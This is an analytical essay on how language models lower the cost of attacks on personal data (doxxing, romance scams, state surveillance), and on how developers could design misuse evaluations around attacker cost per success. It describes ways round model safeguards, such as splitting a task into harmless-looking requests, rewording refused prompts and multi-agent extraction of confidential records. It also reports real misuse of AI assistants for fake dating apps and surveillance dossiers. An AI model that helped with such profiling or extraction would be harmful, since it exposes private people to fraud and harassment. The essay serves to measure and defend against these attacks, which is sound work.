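In *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, Lin, Pi and colleagues compared commercial assistants with software they had built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Ten people agreed to be profiled from public sources. The assistants, which included Claude and ChatGPT Deep Research, often refused. Given only a name, the researchers' software took 1.5 hours, and 81% of its claims were correct. A person doing the same work by hand took 4.2 hours and got 95% right.

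Someone the assistants refused could therefore do the work himself for about $105, at $25 an hour. If he could copy software like this, he would pay only the model fees and the cost of checking the results. Lin and colleagues give no refusal rate, so nobody can calculate the exact value of the refusals. They rightly warn against treating a refusal as proof that the task is infeasible.

*Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that open-weight models limit what refusals can achieve. The researchers had AI agents attempt romance scams on simulated dating, social media and email services. The leading commercial models' safeguards held, and very small models were not capable enough. But medium-sized open models could run the scam and cut its cost by more than 90% compared with human labour. *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21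 of 190 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the researchers ran 19 models ten times each. All 21 runs that reached a bank-transfer request used open models, and the average run cost about 30 cents.

The leading models would have scored nearly full marks on a test of refusals alone, yet a gang could still cut its costs at least tenfold. The refusals may be worth more than this result suggests, because the simulated targets always complied. If an unguarded leading model would persuade twice as many real people as an open one, losing access to it doubles the gang's other costs per victim. The refusals may also be worth less, because the researchers did not try to get around the safeguards, as a determined gang would. The simulation also does not show whether models are cheaper than trafficked workers over weeks of conversation.

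### Why small steps are hard to detect

To profile someone, an agent has to judge whether a search result concerns the right person, extract facts from a page, and merge them with what it already has. Recruiters, journalists and students ask for the same things every day, so a request to summarise a page about a hospital's staff doesn't reveal an attacker's purpose the way a request for a full dossier on the nurse would.

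Chen and colleagues tested a standing instruction that told models to refuse work that invades people's privacy. They applied it separately to four stages of their agent's work, with about 390 to 590 requests in each. Three of the four models refused no requests, and GPT-4o refused 7% of requests in one stage only.

A stricter filter would flag mostly innocent requests, because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million requests belong to attacks, and a filter catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of ordinary requests. It flags 90 attack requests and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flagged request in 100 is part of an attack. A provider would be reluctant to block them all. It could get better evidence from the whole sequence of requests, if it can see it. Splitting the work does add to the attacker's cost, because he needs software to divide the task and combine the results.

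### Account bans and logs

A provider can also close an attacker's account. This adds a cost to each attempt equal to the price of a replacement account divided by the number of attempts an account lasts. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026), a study of identifying people from records of their movements, each attempt by an agent cost an average of $2.24. If a new account cost $20 and lasted for 50 attempts, bans would add 40 cents to each attempt, or 18%. To double the attacker's cost, the provider would have to close each account after about nine attempts.

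No one seems to have published a figure for how many attempts an attacker can make before the provider bans the account. Providers could supply one from their own records. According to EconoTimes, Francis and colleagues list account bans among the things to test next.

The provider's logs may worry an attacker more than a ban, because the police could use them. If logs doubled the blackmailer's 1% chance of punishment, his expected cost of being caught would rise by $500, or about $42 for each of his 12 payments. But as *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* points out, an attacker who runs a model on his own computer leaves no log with a provider. The blackmailer would therefore switch to the open-weight model, which costs him about $21 more per payment. Refusals, bans and logs together add only that $21, so an evaluator who added up their separate values would overstate the protection.

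### False facts and removed records

People can also try to make themselves harder to investigate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with one volunteer, who planted small, reversible falsehoods online. 爱范儿 reports that he thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed his birth year and home town on social media, and altered the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, raising the agent's spending by about 5%. The agent noted in the dossier that the volunteer seemed to be obscuring his details on purpose.

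At the average price of $100 per dossier, 5% is about $5. If the volunteer spent an hour planting the falsehoods, his time probably cost more than that, although every later investigator would face the same added expense. The agent's remark could make matters worse, since a blackmailer might take it as a sign that the target has something to hide. With only one volunteer and deliberately mild falsehoods, the test is weak evidence of what a more elaborate effort could achieve.

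Chen and colleagues added text to personal pages to distract the model or feed it false data. This worked in at most 0.23% of cases.

False information protects people more if it makes the attack fail. Halving the attack's chance of success doubles the cost per success, whereas the invented girlfriend raised that cost by 5%. The agent could check the volunteer's false birth year against other sources, but if the nurse gives her bank an invented name for her dog, a fraudster has nothing to check it against. The dog's real name is then useless to him, however cheaply a model finds it.

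Removing information should also raise the attacker's costs. Chen and colleagues helped several volunteers send erasure requests to websites, and the requests got the original pages removed, then later the copies. In other cases, archives or AI search tools kept information after its author had deleted it. Three quarters of the volunteers who checked their profiles found something that others had published without their consent, so cleaning up one's own accounts is often not enough. An evaluator can measure how much a removal adds to the attacker's cost by running the agent before and after it and comparing the cost per success.

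There seems to be no published test of this kind for data brokers, but the earlier prices for an American address give an estimate. The cheapest source was a people-search site, at $3.33 per correct address. Removing the nurse's record from one site adds nothing to the attacker's cost while another still sells it at that price. If every site removes it, the attacker turns to the model, at $5, so the removal adds $1.67.

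The model may have depended on the same sites, though. If removal cuts its success rate from 80% to 20%, finding an address with the model costs $20. The illegal lookup, at $16.67, is then the cheapest route, and removal adds $13.33 to the attacker's cost. Before models, an attacker without access to an illegal service might have had to pay an investigator $200, so removal would have added nearly $197. A model that can find addresses without the brokers therefore takes away most of the benefit of leaving their databases.

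### Why fixed costs deter small attackers

A website can limit how many pages each visitor downloads, or charge for bulk access. This mostly affects attackers who need everyone's posts, as in the matching attack that searched 89,000 Hacker News accounts. If a limit raised the cost of obtaining the data by ten cents per account, that attack would cost $8,900 more.

| | 987 targets | 20,000 targets |
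|---|---|---|
| People found | 445 | 9,020 |
| Cost per success without the limit | $4.22 | $2.32 |
| Cost per success with the limit | $24.22 | $3.30 |

If finding someone is worth $10, the limit stops the smaller attacker but not the larger one, who spreads the added cost over about 20 times as many people. The limit also stops working once one attacker sells a copy of the data to others. It does nothing against a stalker who wants to read one person's posts, because he downloads no more than an ordinary reader. Limits strict enough to affect him would also affect the site's other users, and Lermen and colleagues point out that users' posts are what makes online communities valuable.

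If refusals by commercial assistants force attackers to build their own software, a gang with 10,000 targets would barely notice the expense. A classmate who wants to expose one person would almost certainly give up, unless someone else had made the software easy to copy. Since many doxxers are ordinary people with a single target, refusals could prevent a good deal of harm even if organised gangs get around them.

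### When a small cost is enough

A safeguard that adds a few cents to the cost of each email can make a barely profitable attack lose money. Suppose a phisher spends five cents on each personalised email and takes $136 from each victim. If 10% of recipients click and 0.6% of those who click become victims, he takes in about eight cents per email and makes a profit of three. If his email provider closes each $20 account after 500 messages, each email costs him another four cents and he loses money. The 0.6% is the lowest rate that Heiding and colleagues considered. At their middle rate of 2.35%, he takes in 32 cents per email and can easily afford the extra cost.

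Attackers' profit margins should often be thin where competition is strong. But in a market as crowded as phishing, raising costs can increase the total amount stolen, as the comparison with overfishing showed. Targeted attacks on ordinary people are still rare, so higher costs should reduce the amount stolen that way.

Safeguards should also reduce the number of people worth attacking. If a safeguard raises the break-even value by 20% and the value of victims has a Pareto tail with exponent α, that number falls by 9% when α is 0.5, 17% when it is 1, and 24% when it is 1.5. Out of 10,000 people worth attacking, roughly 900 to 2,400 would no longer be.

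Several weak defences can also add up to a strong one. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models break-ins to computer systems that have several layers of defence. If an attempt costs c and each of n independent layers lets through a share q of attempts, then

cost per success = c / qⁿ

A safeguard layer that stops half of all attempts doubles the attacker's cost per success. Four such layers would almost offset an 18-fold fall in the cost of an attempt, and a fifth would more than offset it.

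Layers of safeguards multiply the attacker's cost only if the layers are independent and the attacker doesn't learn from failed attempts. Suppose three layers each stop nine attempts in ten, and each attempt costs $2. An attacker who starts afresh every time needs about 1,000 attempts, which cost $2,000. If he remembers how he got past each layer, he needs only about 27 attempts, according to Lohn's formula for attackers who learn, and spends about $54.

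Lohn proposes making each attempt risk discovery. In one of his examples, a system has 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. The chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through all 15 layers is then below 5%. A company can watch its own network for such attempts, but the nurse can't see who is searching for her. Her email provider and bank have a better chance of noticing an attack when the attacker writes to her or tries to move her money.

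## Checking the estimates against real attacks

If models have made attacks on personal data much cheaper, crime should already be changing in the ways the break-even calculation predicts. When the break-even value falls, attackers can profitably pursue less lucrative targets. They can tailor messages they used to send in bulk, and write in languages that weren't worth hiring a translator for. They should also need fewer staff per victim. The table lists evidence that could reveal each change, along with other possible causes of the same pattern.

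| Prediction | Evidence that could reveal it | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| More victims from whom attackers gain little | The number of victims rises while the median loss falls | People report small losses more often |
| More tailoring in mass attacks | A growing share of bulk messages mention facts about the recipient | Stolen customer lists get cheaper, and ordinary software copies details from them |
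| More attacks in neglected languages and countries | Complaints rise fastest in places that had little fraud in the local language | Cryptocurrency makes it easier to collect money there |
| Fewer staff for each victim | Leaked payrolls and court records list fewer workers per victim | Police break up the largest gangs |

### Cheaper old attacks and new ones

A model can replace labour in attacks that would have happened anyway, or it can lead to additional attacks. Suppose a gang spends $100 on each person it attacks. It would gain an average of $150 each from 1,000 people and $40 each from another 4,000, and it can tell the two groups apart. A model then cuts the cost to $20 a person.

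| | Without the model | With the model, same targets | With the model, new targets too |
|---|---|---|---|
| People attacked | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Spending | $100,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Profit | $50,000 | $130,000 | $210,000 |

If the gang uses the model only to save labour, it makes more money from the same 1,000 people. The pool of victims grows only when the gang adds the other 4,000, who were worth too little to attack when each attack cost $100. The gang uses AI in every attack in both of the last two columns, so the share of attacks that involve AI doesn't show whether the pool has grown.

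Saving labour can still harm more people indirectly. A model that succeeds more often against the same 1,000 people will cause losses for more of them. Higher profits can also pay for expansion. *The Business of Exploitation* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025) describes how scam groups in Southeast Asia use their profits to gain influence over officials, which reduces scrutiny and lets the groups grow.

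### Scam centres

Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil to a compound in Myanmar, where he posed online as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman and had four days to make each target fall in love with her. He told reporters for AP's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) that he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month. They included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a security guard in Poland.

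That is nearly 1,700 people a day, so most of them probably received little more than an opening message. If the compound spent $10 a day on him, as assumed earlier for such a worker, each target cost about 0.6 cents. At that price it makes sense to write to almost anyone with a phone. But AP does not report how many of the 50,000 lost money, so the records are better evidence of whom scammers approach than of who pays them.

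Koorimannil used software built on American AI models. In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) analysed two sets of such tools for C4ADS, a nonprofit that worked with AP. One program translates between more than 100 languages and lets a worker hold conversations in several at once. It also includes a chatbot based on GPT-4 that helps workers pose as experts in fields they know nothing about.

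These tools fit the prediction about neglected languages, but their effect is hard to measure. One of the four translation services in the program is Google Translate, which is much older than ChatGPT, so the fair comparison is with a worker who has a free translator. Scammers who bought the tools took in tens of millions of dollars, according to a blockchain analysis that AP commissioned, but nobody knows how much they would have made without the tools.

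The prediction about staff needs qualifying, because staff per victim can fall while the total workforce grows. If each worker can now handle more victims, a gang may want more workers. Di Girolamo points out that good translation software also makes hiring easier, since a compound can recruit workers whatever languages they speak. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam network in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet that used ChatGPT to create advertisements for "chatter" jobs, with flights and meals included. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that another centre, probably in Myanmar, used it to assign desks and dormitory places.

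Small crews also exist. Trend Micro tracks a Russian speaker who used a model to pose as a patriotic American veteran on a Telegram channel, where he targeted followers of conspiracy theories for cryptocurrency fraud. Before language models, he might have needed a native speaker to write for him. One case can't show whether such operators are becoming more common, but court records over several years could.

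### Dating apps with thousands of invented people

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with characters played by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The apps advertised all their members as human. Users got a limited number of messages and matches, and paid for more with coins bought in the app.

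The studio also recruited real people, who made up about a quarter of the profiles. They handled live video calls and followed users on social media, which Claude couldn't do. A smaller model generated three possible replies to each message, and the worker tapped one. The studio paid people only for the steps that still needed them, which is consistent with the bottleneck formula.

Anthropic gives no costs or revenue, but we can roughly estimate the cost. At the prices used earlier for a long romance scam, a message costs about two-thirds of a cent, so 2.36 million messages would cost about $15,500. A worker who sent 100 messages a day in each of 20 conversations would need 1,180 working days to send that many.

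| Who writes the messages | Cost for two weeks | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| Model at the prices used earlier | $15,500 | 62 cents |
| Model at a tenth of those prices | $1,550 | 6 cents |
| Workers at $10 a day | $11,800 | 47 cents |
| Workers at $50 a day | $59,000 | $2.36 |

The wages and prices are invented, but in every row the studio could cover the cost of conversation by taking a few dollars or less from each user. The studio therefore fits the prediction about low-value victims better than the scam centres do. It may still be a case of replaced labour, because a studio that paid $50 a day could have made a profit if users spent $3 on average. Deciding between the two explanations would require the studio's accounts, especially what users spent and what the studio paid its human workers.

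### State surveillance

The clearest example of a smaller staff in the same Anthropic report is a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups. The unit once had many teams of analysts. Anthropic says it has shrunk to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its files list targets' birth dates, social media accounts, scandals and anything else officials could use as leverage.

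In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three mobile networks, and a language model can write a dossier on the user of any number. At the consultant's request, the software produces them without requiring a court order, although Malian law requires one for some records. Anthropic closed his account, but the platform runs on local models and still works. The consultant's labour was a fixed cost, and each further dossier probably costs the agency very little.

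Language is also less of an obstacle for governments. A Chinese operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur fighters. The model wrote in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The operator also used it for the scoring step described earlier, having it search conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups for people who might be easier to recruit because they had money troubles or relatives still in Xinjiang.

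According to Antipov, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, said that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more effective. He also said that these governments did not need the company's most powerful models. This counts against the view of Carlini and colleagues that models will do little to help states.

It is less clear that more people are under surveillance. Anthropic notes that nearly all the operators targeted the same dissident and diaspora communities as before, but the targets within those communities ranged from cardinals to private citizens. One Iranian organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. To find out how much of this is new, a researcher would need to know how many files the agencies opened in earlier years and what share of them concerned people with no public role.

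### Doxxing tools and a performer's name

Since October 2025, users of an anonymous message board known for organising harassment have discussed at least three AI doxxing tools. Researchers at Open Measures found the tools, according to Antipov. The developers connected existing models to databases of leaked information, so that a user could enter a name and get back email addresses, accounts and locations. One developer claimed that his tool, released in March 2026, could compile a full dossier from a single request.

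The researchers found finished reports on at least four private individuals, and mentions of the tools on another forum and a Discord channel. Forum members warned each other that the models mixed people up and invented details. As the earlier discussion of wrong names suggests, the harassers have little reason to check the results.

With these tools, someone with a single target avoids the fixed cost of building the software. Four reports are too few to establish that doxxing has increased, and forum members might have exposed the same people by hand anyway. Researchers could repeat the method of Snyder and colleagues, who collected doxxing files from three websites in 2016 and 2017, to see whether there are now more files and whether more of the victims have no public profile.

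An ordinary chatbot can be enough to expose someone. CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* reports that Grok, xAI's chatbot, revealed the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012. She said that her legal name had not been public before then, and that other AI systems had since spread her information across the internet.

It is unclear how hard it would have been for a person to find her name by searching, so nobody can calculate the cost uplift. But the case shows a limitation of the cost per success, which counts only what the attacker who finds the information spends. Once the name is public, later harassers can look it up for free. Publishing one correct answer can therefore make many more attacks worthwhile, even if the person who asked the question meant no harm.

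### What crime statistics can show

The 2025 annual report from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) is the first to include a section on AI. IC3 received just over 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. It received 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds, up from 859,532 in 2024, with losses of nearly $21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Complaints that mentioned AI therefore made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses.

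| Complaints in 2025 | Average loss |
|---|---|
| All complaints | about $21,000 |
| Cyber-enabled fraud | about $39,000 |
| Complaints that mention AI | about $40,000 |

The last figure is nearly the same as the average for cyber-enabled fraud. We might expect it to be lower than the others if AI mainly led to attacks on people with less to lose. The similarity is weak evidence against that prediction, because a complaint counts as AI-related only if someone noticed the AI. Victims can rarely tell that a model wrote a text message, though they can often recognise a fake video of a celebrity. Investment scams, which tend to involve large sums, made up $632 million of the $893 million. The FBI says that the AI figures may be too low.

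Averages also hide small losses. A few people who lose their savings can keep the average high while thousands of others lose $20 each. People who spent a little on a dating app may never learn that they were talking to a model, and those who do may not bother to tell the FBI. Official statistics are therefore least reliable for the small losses that the cost model predicts.

Much fraud goes unreported. Di Girolamo puts reported fraud losses in the United States at $12.5 billion in 2024, up from $5.9 billion in 2021. AP cites a Federal Trade Commission estimate that actual losses in 2024 were nearly $200 billion. If these figures cover the same kinds of fraud, victims reported about 6% of what they lost. If that share rose to 7%, reported losses would increase by a sixth even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

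Romance fraud deserves particular attention because models can take over so much of the conversation. IC3 recorded $929 million in romance fraud losses in 2025, up 38% in a year, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. Losses could have risen because scammers reached more people, took more from each victim, or targeted victims who were more likely to complain. Only the first would mean that the pool had grown.

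Fraud would probably have increased without language models. The Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap* attributes the growth of scam centres to weak governance, limited policing, lax cryptocurrency regulation and the spread of digital services. Scam centre operators also keep finding new sites. AP reports that at least 25 compounds have appeared deep inside Myanmar since a crackdown along the Thai border in late 2025.

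There seems to be no published study that separates the effect of AI from these other causes, and no official count of AI-assisted doxxing or harassment. A researcher could start by comparing languages. Models became fluent in some languages earlier than in others, so if they cause new fraud, complaints from speakers of each language should begin to rise faster soon after models can write that language well. Cryptocurrency and changes in policing would be less likely to follow the same timetable. The comparison would need complaints that record the language of the scam.

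### The case for doubting that much has changed

One reason for doubt is that old methods still work. OpenAI found in 2025 that most of the scam activity it disrupted used AI in existing schemes, mainly to translate, write messages and create social media posts. A gang with a profitable script has little reason to invent another. The finding is good evidence that models have produced few new kinds of scam, but it doesn't show whether scammers have found new victims, since a gang could use its old script on people it would previously have ignored.

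Criminals also have to collect their money and keep the police away. Payment can be the hardest part of a fraud to replace, as the online pharmacies found when they lost their banks. Loughlin (2026), in *Digital Crime, Dirty Money and the State*, argues that scam operations become established in particular countries because of their ties to those in power. Cheaper messages will not increase a scam compound's income by much if it can launder only a limited amount of money, or if officials will protect only a limited number of buildings.

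Laundering may limit scam centres less than the need for money mules limits bank thieves. Amerhauser and Thill describe a market of specialised launderers who work for many gangs and keep a percentage of what they move, which doesn't make small payments unprofitable as a fixed fee would. The need for political protection is a more convincing limit, but it applies mainly to large compounds. The dating-app studio collected payments through its apps, and someone who posts a stranger's address doesn't need a launderer or a corrupt official.

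Reports from AI companies are a poor guide to how common these attacks are, since each company sees only the misuse it catches on its own models. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI could tell that the network in Poipet might have dealt with hundreds of people, but not how much they lost. Companies may also miss a great deal, particularly when attackers run open-weight models on their own computers.

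OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. This should lower scammers' chance of success, but the two uses are hard to compare. A scammer can translate a message once and send it to thousands of people, while someone who asks about a suspicious text usually protects only themselves.

The sceptics' best evidence is about labour costs. *Inside the economics of Southeast Asia's scam centers* (Hansen, 2026) describes a system of "paid but forced labor", and Amerhauser and Thill report that many workers receive little or no basic salary. Compounds overcharge them for food and medicine until they are in debt, and some families pay a ransom to get a relative out. A worker could therefore cost a gang much less than $10 a day, or even bring in money. Replacing such workers with a model might save nothing, which fits what insiders told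 Gressel and colleagues about why people rather than models still run the scams.

So far, gangs seem to have given models to their workers more often than they have replaced workers with models. Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) cites a man held at a compound in Myanmar, who said that many of the forced labourers around him used the free version of ChatGPT to write to Americans. A gang can cut its costs this way without dismissing anyone. If a worker costs $10 a day and software lets him handle 100 conversations instead of 20, the cost per conversation falls from 50 cents to 10.

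Scam compounds that don't pay their workers still pay recruiters for each person delivered, as well as rent and bribes. These costs are hard to estimate from the outside, so an evaluator who studies scam centres should calculate the uplift for several labour costs, including one close to zero.

Low labour costs in the compounds are a poor guide to the costs for attackers who have no access to forced labour. Without a model, the nurse's former classmate has to search for her himself or pay someone an ordinary wage to do it.

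## Designing a misuse evaluation around attacker cost

Crime statistics appear long after a model's release and rarely separate its effect from other causes. A developer who wants an answer before release can have people and models carry out the same attack on volunteers, then compare what each success costs. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Define the attacker, what they know at the start and what they want.
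2. Recruit subjects who consent, and record the true answers before anyone searches.
3. Run the same task in at least three arms (groups that use different means): people with ordinary tools, the best open-weight model, and the model under test.
4. Log every cost of every attempt, including failures.
5. Plot success against spending for each arm.
6. Calculate the cost per success and the break-even value, with a range of uncertainty.
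7. Report which groups of people become worth attacking.

### Choosing subjects

The evaluator should collect the true answers before showing volunteers any findings, because a person who has already seen a plausible finding may accept it too easily. According to 爱范儿, Paleka and colleagues set their 88 questions in advance. Questions set in advance can't cover unexpected findings, such as the affair their agent uncovered in one of the dossiers, so volunteers should also review whatever else each arm finds. The evaluator should report those findings separately.

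The choice of subjects can greatly change the cost of each correct identification. Lermen and colleagues identified 67% of the Hacker News users in their test, but 25% to 52% in two smaller samples of Reddit users, who were academics and people discussing their careers. At the same price per run, a correct identification would cost up to 2.7 times as much on Reddit.

People who volunteer for a privacy study may be easier to find than average, since those who guard their privacy most closely are unlikely to sign up. To correct for this, someone who takes no further part in the test could spend ten minutes searching for each volunteer and grade how easy that volunteer is to find. The evaluator can then report a separate result for each grade.

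### Making the arms comparable

Every arm should start with the same information and have access to the same search engine and databases. Lermen and colleagues point out that their agent relied on a commercial web search system, so they could not tell how much of its success came from the model and how much from the search. A developer needs to know this to decide which of the two to safeguard, although it makes no difference to an attacker.

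In the human arm, the evaluator should assign subjects to investigators at random, and no investigator should work on the same subject twice, because someone who has already found a piece of information will find it faster the next time. The evaluator also has to decide whether the investigators may use older AI models. If they may, the test measures what the new model adds to the tools people already have.

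Expert set-up can distort the comparison between models. A developer's engineers might spend weeks writing instructions for their own model and an afternoon on the open-weight model, which would exaggerate the uplift. They should spend the same number of hours on each model and record those hours. A further run of the ordinary product, without special set-up, would show what a beginner could do.

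The evaluator should test the model with its safeguards off, to measure what an attacker could do after getting past them, and with its safeguards on, to measure how much the planned release would help attackers. When the safeguards are on, testers have to keep trying after the first refusal, as an attacker would. Lermen and colleagues describe an earlier attack by a researcher named Li, who got past a model's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and identified six of 24 scientists from their interviews. The evaluator should allow such methods and log the time they take.

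Test results can also depend on the account used. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A tester with a new account might therefore get answers that a flagged user would not.

### Budgets, time limits and when to stop

It is hard to give people and models equal resources. Paleka and colleagues' agent needed $16 to match the investigators, which would pay for about 13 minutes of an investigator's time, so a test at equal budgets would heavily favour the agent. A test at equal time can also mislead, because an agent could run hundreds of searches at once during an investigator's four hours, at a much higher cost.

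The best solution is to set a generous spending limit and record how much each arm has spent whenever it finds something. The evaluator can then plot a curve of success against spending for each arm. The horizontal distance between two curves shows the difference in cost for the same success, and the vertical distance shows the difference in success for the same spending.

Equal budgets work better when both arms use the same kind of resource. *SwarmLeak* (Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four attackers working together could extract more confidential information from an AI agent than one could. The victim agent had access to a record, such as a hospital patient's, and instructions not to post certain details in a group chat. The attackers posed as its colleagues. All of them ran on GLM 5.2, an open-weight model.

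A lone attacker had 200,000 tokens per run, and a team of four shared the same number, including the tokens it used for private planning. If each member of the team had received 200,000, the team might have done better only because it had four times as many tokens. With 24 scenarios and seven strategies, the researchers ran each arrangement 168 times against each of five victim models. None of the five leaked information to the team more often than to the lone attacker. The largest difference was on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which leaked in 58.9% of runs against one attacker and 44.6% against four.

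Attacks that use the same number of tokens can still cost different amounts. Farajidizaji and colleagues counted the conversation history again each time a model reread it, but some providers charge less for text they have already processed. A team probably rereads more, so an equal budget in dollars might have given it more turns. The researchers acknowledge that counting tokens differently could change the result.

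The experiment also stopped each run at the first leak. That is a suitable test for an attacker who needs only one detail, but a fraudster who needs all five protected details would keep going. On the model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the first leak gave a lone attacker an average of 85% of the protected details and a team an average of 68%. The experiment can't show whether the team would soon have obtained the rest.

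None of the study's three measures records how many tokens a leak took, but the results allow a rough estimate of the cost per leak for the most resistant models. GLM 5.2 leaked once in 168 runs against a lone attacker. If tokens cost $1.25 per million, a full run costs 25 cents, so that leak cost about $42. Muse Glimmer 30B never leaked in 336 runs, but the researchers say this doesn't rule out a leak rate of about 1%. At that rate, a leak would cost about $25. An evaluator who sees no successes can give a minimum for the cost per success, but can't conclude that the attack is impossible.

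In a search for a person, each investigator or agent should decide when to stop and submit a final answer, and the evaluator should score it afterwards. The evaluator should not stop a run as soon as it reaches the right answer, because a real attacker wouldn't know the answer was right and might spend another hour confirming it or drop it for a wrong one.

### What developers test now

Developers' published tests on personal data mostly measure how often a model gives a harmful reply. OpenAI's 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate software, reports that 99.6% of its replies were safe for one category of personal data and 98.8% for a more restricted one. On a harder set of requests, the agent scored 93.2% and OpenAI's earlier model o3 scored 92.5%.

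These scores are a poor measure of the attacker's cost. If 6.8% of attempts get an unsafe reply and each refusal costs two cents, an attacker spends an average of less than 30 cents on refusals before the first unsafe reply. That calculation assumes that every attempt is equally likely to get one, but the model may refuse some requests every time. An unsafe reply may also be wrong or useless, and the scores don't measure how often that happens.

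In June 2026, Anthropic reported updating its multi-turn tests of requests for tracking and surveillance. It found that Claude Sonnet 5 handled harmful requests about as well as an earlier model and tended to raise concerns about a user's purpose sooner.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, also covers agents that users direct to write malicious code, misuse a computer or run an influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored in the range on influence campaigns that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and the targets were simulated. A fraud test with simulated victims would have the second problem too.

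According to 爱范儿, Paleka and colleagues want companies to assess intrusive investigations of ordinary people before release, as they do cyberattacks. Anthropic's card has a chapter on cyberattacks that covers what the model can do, which requests the safeguards block, and how well the safeguards resist attempts to bypass them. A similar chapter on investigations would report what an agent can find out about volunteers with safeguards off, and how much of that it can still find with safeguards on.

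But if developers copied only the measures of ability, they would miss much of the effect. Anthropic already measures cost for legitimate work, and found that the new model matched or exceeded Claude Fable 5 on several coding benchmarks at about half the cost per task. If the same were true of investigations, an attacker could investigate about twice as many people for the same money, even if accuracy and refusal scores stayed the same.

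The thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, do not fit these attacks well either. One of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons is whether a model could replace rare experts. Finding a nurse's address doesn't require rare expertise, and no single case would be a catastrophe. The harm comes from the number of cases, which depends on the cost of each attack.

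Rijo (2026), in *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*, reports that MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, has drafted a list of these risks and plans benchmarks for 2027. The benchmark designers could ask testers to log spending from the start, which would be much easier than reconstructing it later.

### What a test of completion misses

Researchers in other fields have measured uplift with randomised trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) studied 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

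A trial like this improves on a benchmark by testing real work and including people who don't have the model. Completion is also a sensible outcome to measure for dangerous biology, where a novice may be unable to finish however much time and money they have, and a single success could be disastrous. But with personal data, most people could finish many of the tasks if they had enough time.

Suppose two groups, one with a language model and one without, have four hours to find someone's address, and 90% of each group succeed. People without the model take two hours on average. People with it take ten minutes and pay a $2 fee. A trial that measured only completion would show no difference, but if their time is valued at $25 an hour, the model reduces the cost per success from about $56 to about $7. If the time limit were 30 minutes, hardly anyone without the model would finish, and the same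 trial would appear to show that the model gives attackers a new capability.

The cost per success also helps with arguments about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. If someone defends a release by saying that anyone can already find an address with a search engine, cost uplift measures how much risk the model adds.

Marginal comparisons, which measure each new model against the best one already available, can hide a large cumulative drop in the attacker's cost. If each release cuts the cost by 20%, each looks harmless, but after ten releases the cost has fallen by a factor of about nine. Evaluators should therefore also compare every model with a fixed reference, such as the cost of the attack using ordinary tools in a particular year.

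### A complete evaluation

The following evaluation is invented but covers every step. A real report could use the headings in the left column as a template, followed by the cost log and the results.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A blackmailer who values their time at $25 an hour |
| Starting information | A forum nickname and its public posts |
| Aim | The owner's real name, to demand money |
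| Subjects | 280 volunteers: 40 easy to find, 40 average, 200 hard to find |
| Share of the forum's users | 10% easy to find, 30% average, 60% hard to find |
| Arms | People, the best open-weight model, the new model without safeguards, the new model as released |
| Limits | Four hours or $20 in fees per account; each tester or agent decides when to stop |
| Set-up | 80 hours for each model |
| Decision rule | Strengthen the safeguards if release makes a group profitable to attack when a payment is worth $1,000 |

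The group of hard-to-find people is larger because successes are rare among them and a small group would give an unreliable estimate. The average costs per account in the log are below.

| Cost per account | People | Open-weight model | New model, no safeguards | New model, as released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | $50.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $6.25 |
| Model fees or computing | none | $1.20 | $2.20 | $1.95 |
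| Searches and databases | $2.00 | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Total | $52.00 | $7.00 | $8.00 | $9.00 |

Safeguards raise the labour cost because testers spend time rewording refused requests. They lower the fees slightly because refused runs end early.

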